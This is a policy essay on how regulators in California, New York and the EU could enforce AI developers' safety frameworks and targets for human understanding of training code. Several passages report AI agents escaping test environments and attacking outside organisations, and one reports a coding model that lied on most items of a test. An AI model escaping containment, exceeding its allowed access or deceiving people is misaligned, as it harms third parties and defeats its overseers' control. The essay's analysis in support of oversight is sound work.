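An AI regulator that accepted a target for human understanding and then relied on the developer's staff to check it could make similar mistakes. The code might change after the check, and the employees who knew that the team no longer understood it would report to managers who had a release date to meet. Congress reformed the FAA's system in 2020, requiring the agency to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and allowing it to fine managers who interfere with them. A legislature could apply both rules to the staff who run a developer's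 comprehension audits.

### What AI regulators can find out

California's Office of Emergency Services, which is mainly a disaster agency, receives developers' reports under SB 53 but cannot fine a developer or inspect its offices. It also relies on developers to notice incidents. As Kodama and Chen explain, the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it.

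The weakness of that arrangement became clear in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The company later admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Many of the others may have fallen outside SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

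California's Attorney General can investigate and sue, but has many other laws to enforce. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". That would help it read a framework critically, although one expert could not examine engineers at every developer. New York's office opens in January 2027, inside a department that has long supervised banks and insurers. It may be better at this work than California's agencies, but it has no record yet.

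The EU's AI Office has more people and stronger powers. It had 140 staff in June 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a panel of 60 independent experts to advise the office. Since August the office has been able to demand information and access to models. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August, that sets out how officials get that access, appoint outside experts and run cases that may lead to fines.

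Forty people spread over a dozen developers is about three each, while the FAA had 45 for Boeing alone and still missed the danger. The comparison is a little unfair, because an airliner has far more parts to check than a framework has rules. Three people could read a developer's framework and question its weak points. They could also run the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose, if the developer let them in. But the AI Act gives officials access to models, including source code, and does not expressly let them examine the engineers. Officials could therefore inspect the code without being able to establish whether anyone at the developer understood it.

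### What a penalty costs a large developer

Even if a regulator proves a violation, it may not be able to impose a penalty large enough to be costly for the developer. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annualised revenue in early 2026, while OpenAI's valuation was $730 billion. The table shows how large the maximum penalties would be for a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year.

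| Penalty | Maximum | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1m | 26 minutes |
| SB 53, forty violations | $40m | 18 hours |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | $3m | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600m | 11 days |

Suppose a new model would bring in $100 million a month, and a team needs a month to learn how its training code works. A developer that cared only about money would release the model on time and pay California's $1 million penalty. The European fine would change that decision if the Commission were reasonably likely to impose it. A 20% chance of a $600 million fine has an expected cost of $120 million, which is more than the $100 million lost by waiting. A lawsuit can also embarrass a company with customers and investors, so the maximum fine understates the deterrent. But that embarrassment depends on a regulator bringing a case that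 people can understand, and an engineer's inability to explain the data pipeline is less alarming than a cyberattack.

### The first complaint about a broken framework

The first public accusation that a developer had broken its own framework under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

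OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its own framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. OpenAI said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, but also that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. Other readers of the framework, including the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

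California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation and appears to have taken no public action on the complaint by early December. This does not mean that OpenAI was right, since the office may have investigated privately or decided that a vague sentence was a poor basis for its first case.

A target for human understanding would be open to the same dispute. If a framework promised that an engineer would "understand" every major change, the developer could later say that it had meant the general design, and that its substitute test had shown enough understanding. Under the offshore system, an official could have asked what the sentence meant before work started. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships. A legislature that did not want to create such a body could at least tell courts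 to interpret unclear promises against the developer that wrote them, as they often do with insurance contracts.

The Midas Project has accused other developers too. Google promised in its framework to run new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 its updated "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said the mode ran on. Google pointed to its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had run more. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI set a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on one test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model for coding. Gallagher's accounts come from an organisation that campaigns on the issue, but they identify specific promises that a regulator could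 check.

Anthropic made enforcement harder in a different way, by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, while the company's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If Anthropic put an understanding target only in the voluntary policy, California probably could not penalise the company for missing it, unless Anthropic had misled people about it. A law could prevent this by treating every published safety commitment as part of the framework. Some companies would then publish fewer commitments, so it might be better to require the understanding target in the compliance framework itself.

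### Agents that left their test environments

Regulators have acted more forcefully on the cyberattacks. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that the company had failed to confirm its isolated test environment really was isolated. California opened a formal investigation in September, announced a subpoena for documents at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued on 16 November.

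The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance rather than SB 53, which also seems to fit these allegations. One likely reason is that a court can order OpenAI to change its behaviour under the cited laws, whereas SB 53 provides for a penalty. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each of the two OpenAI entities could owe up to $200,000. The total might be far larger if the court also counted misleading statements to customers.

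*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. The state alleges in its complaint that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has ruled on either side's account. If the state's is accurate, a developer can resist a subpoena, California's strongest investigative tool, for weeks. It would be even easier for a developer to give vague answers to questions about what its engineers understood.

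In Europe, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Anthropic's case concerns a model that gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the questions cover security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The other topics the Commission has named are outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used; it has not named human understanding of the code.

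*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations may open in December or January. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. The Commission's main legal problem is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that a company had put into service an agent that escaped from a test.

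An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Stanciuc also reports a wider theory that the incidents show the companies failed to assess risk properly during internal research.

The result matters for targets on human understanding because the team of thirty does all its work before a model goes on the market. If Scannell is right, the Commission has no power over that work. On the official's view, it could act only after the badly understood code had contributed to harm outside the company. The wider theory might let it ask earlier whether anyone understood the code, but a legislature that wanted the Commission to have that power should write it into the Act rather than wait for a court to find it there.

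### From a question to a halt on releases

Suppose the developer in California has promised in its legal framework that a named engineer can explain every major change to the training code, but an auditor finds that nobody can explain the latest rewrite. The table lists the steps a regulator following the enforcement pyramid might want, from mildest to most severe, and whether each exists now.

| Step | California | European Union |
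|---|---|---|
| Informal question or letter | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory demand for information | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Notice to fix the failure by a date | **Missing** | Yes, if the failure breaks the Act |
| Binding promise from the developer | Only by settling a legal dispute | Yes, if officials find a serious risk |
| Small fixed penalty | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Large financial penalty | Up to $1m per violation | Up to 3% of turnover, if the failure breaks the Act |
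| Halt on releases | Only if a court orders it | Yes, if necessary, by restricting or withdrawing the model |
| Criminal prosecution for missing the target | **Missing** | **Missing** |

The European column looks much better, but every entry below the second depends on showing that a missed target breaks the Act or creates a serious risk. European law does not currently require the target, and the research exemption may protect the work. New York will start with nearly the same gaps as California, although its new office might fill some by making rules.

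California's enforcement pyramid has a gap in the middle, the part Scott considers most important. An official who thinks a letter is too weak has to open an investigation and then persuade a court. In the Hugging Face case, about four months passed between the attack and the lawsuit, and a trial could take years. The team of thirty may rewrite its training code every week, so the code will probably have been replaced by the time a judge hears the case.

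A compliance notice would be the most useful addition. The regulator could give the team thirty days to study the rewrite and pass a second audit. If the team failed, the developer could face a fixed penalty for each week it kept using the code. The regulator could then, on its own authority, place a hold on any model trained with that code, which the developer could challenge quickly in court. Officials would lift the hold as soon as the team passed. A company that reported its own failure could start with the notice rather than a subpoena, so it would have less reason to hide the failure.

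California has already obtained more from a developer when it could withhold something the developer wanted. OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, and the Attorney General, who supervises charities, could have gone to court to stop it. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) reports that, after long negotiations, the office won promises that safety would have priority. That leverage came from OpenAI's unusual history as a nonprofit and will seldom be available again. A legislature could create similar leverage by requiring an accepted target before some releases.

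### Outside evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could give regulators much better information. An evaluator who sees the code and talks to engineers every day would notice a team losing track of its work long before an official in Brussels or Sacramento did. Unlike Boeing's representatives, the evaluator would not be an employee of the company it examines.

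But the developer still decides which evaluators come in, what they may see, how long they stay and what they may publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's October assessment. Evaluators may also spend their time testing models and never ask an engineer to explain anything. Even a diligent evaluator can apply only the standard it is given, and Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the requirements were easy to meet.

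Suppose an embedded evaluator learns on Tuesday that nobody can explain the rewritten code, and the head of research plans to start the training run on Thursday. Under a voluntary arrangement, the evaluator can object and perhaps publish a report months later, after the company has removed confidential information. If the law required the evaluator to tell the regulator the same day, and let the regulator hold the run until the team passed an audit, the regulator could act before training began. The developer should also need the regulator's consent to replace an evaluator, since otherwise it could replace one for stopping a run.
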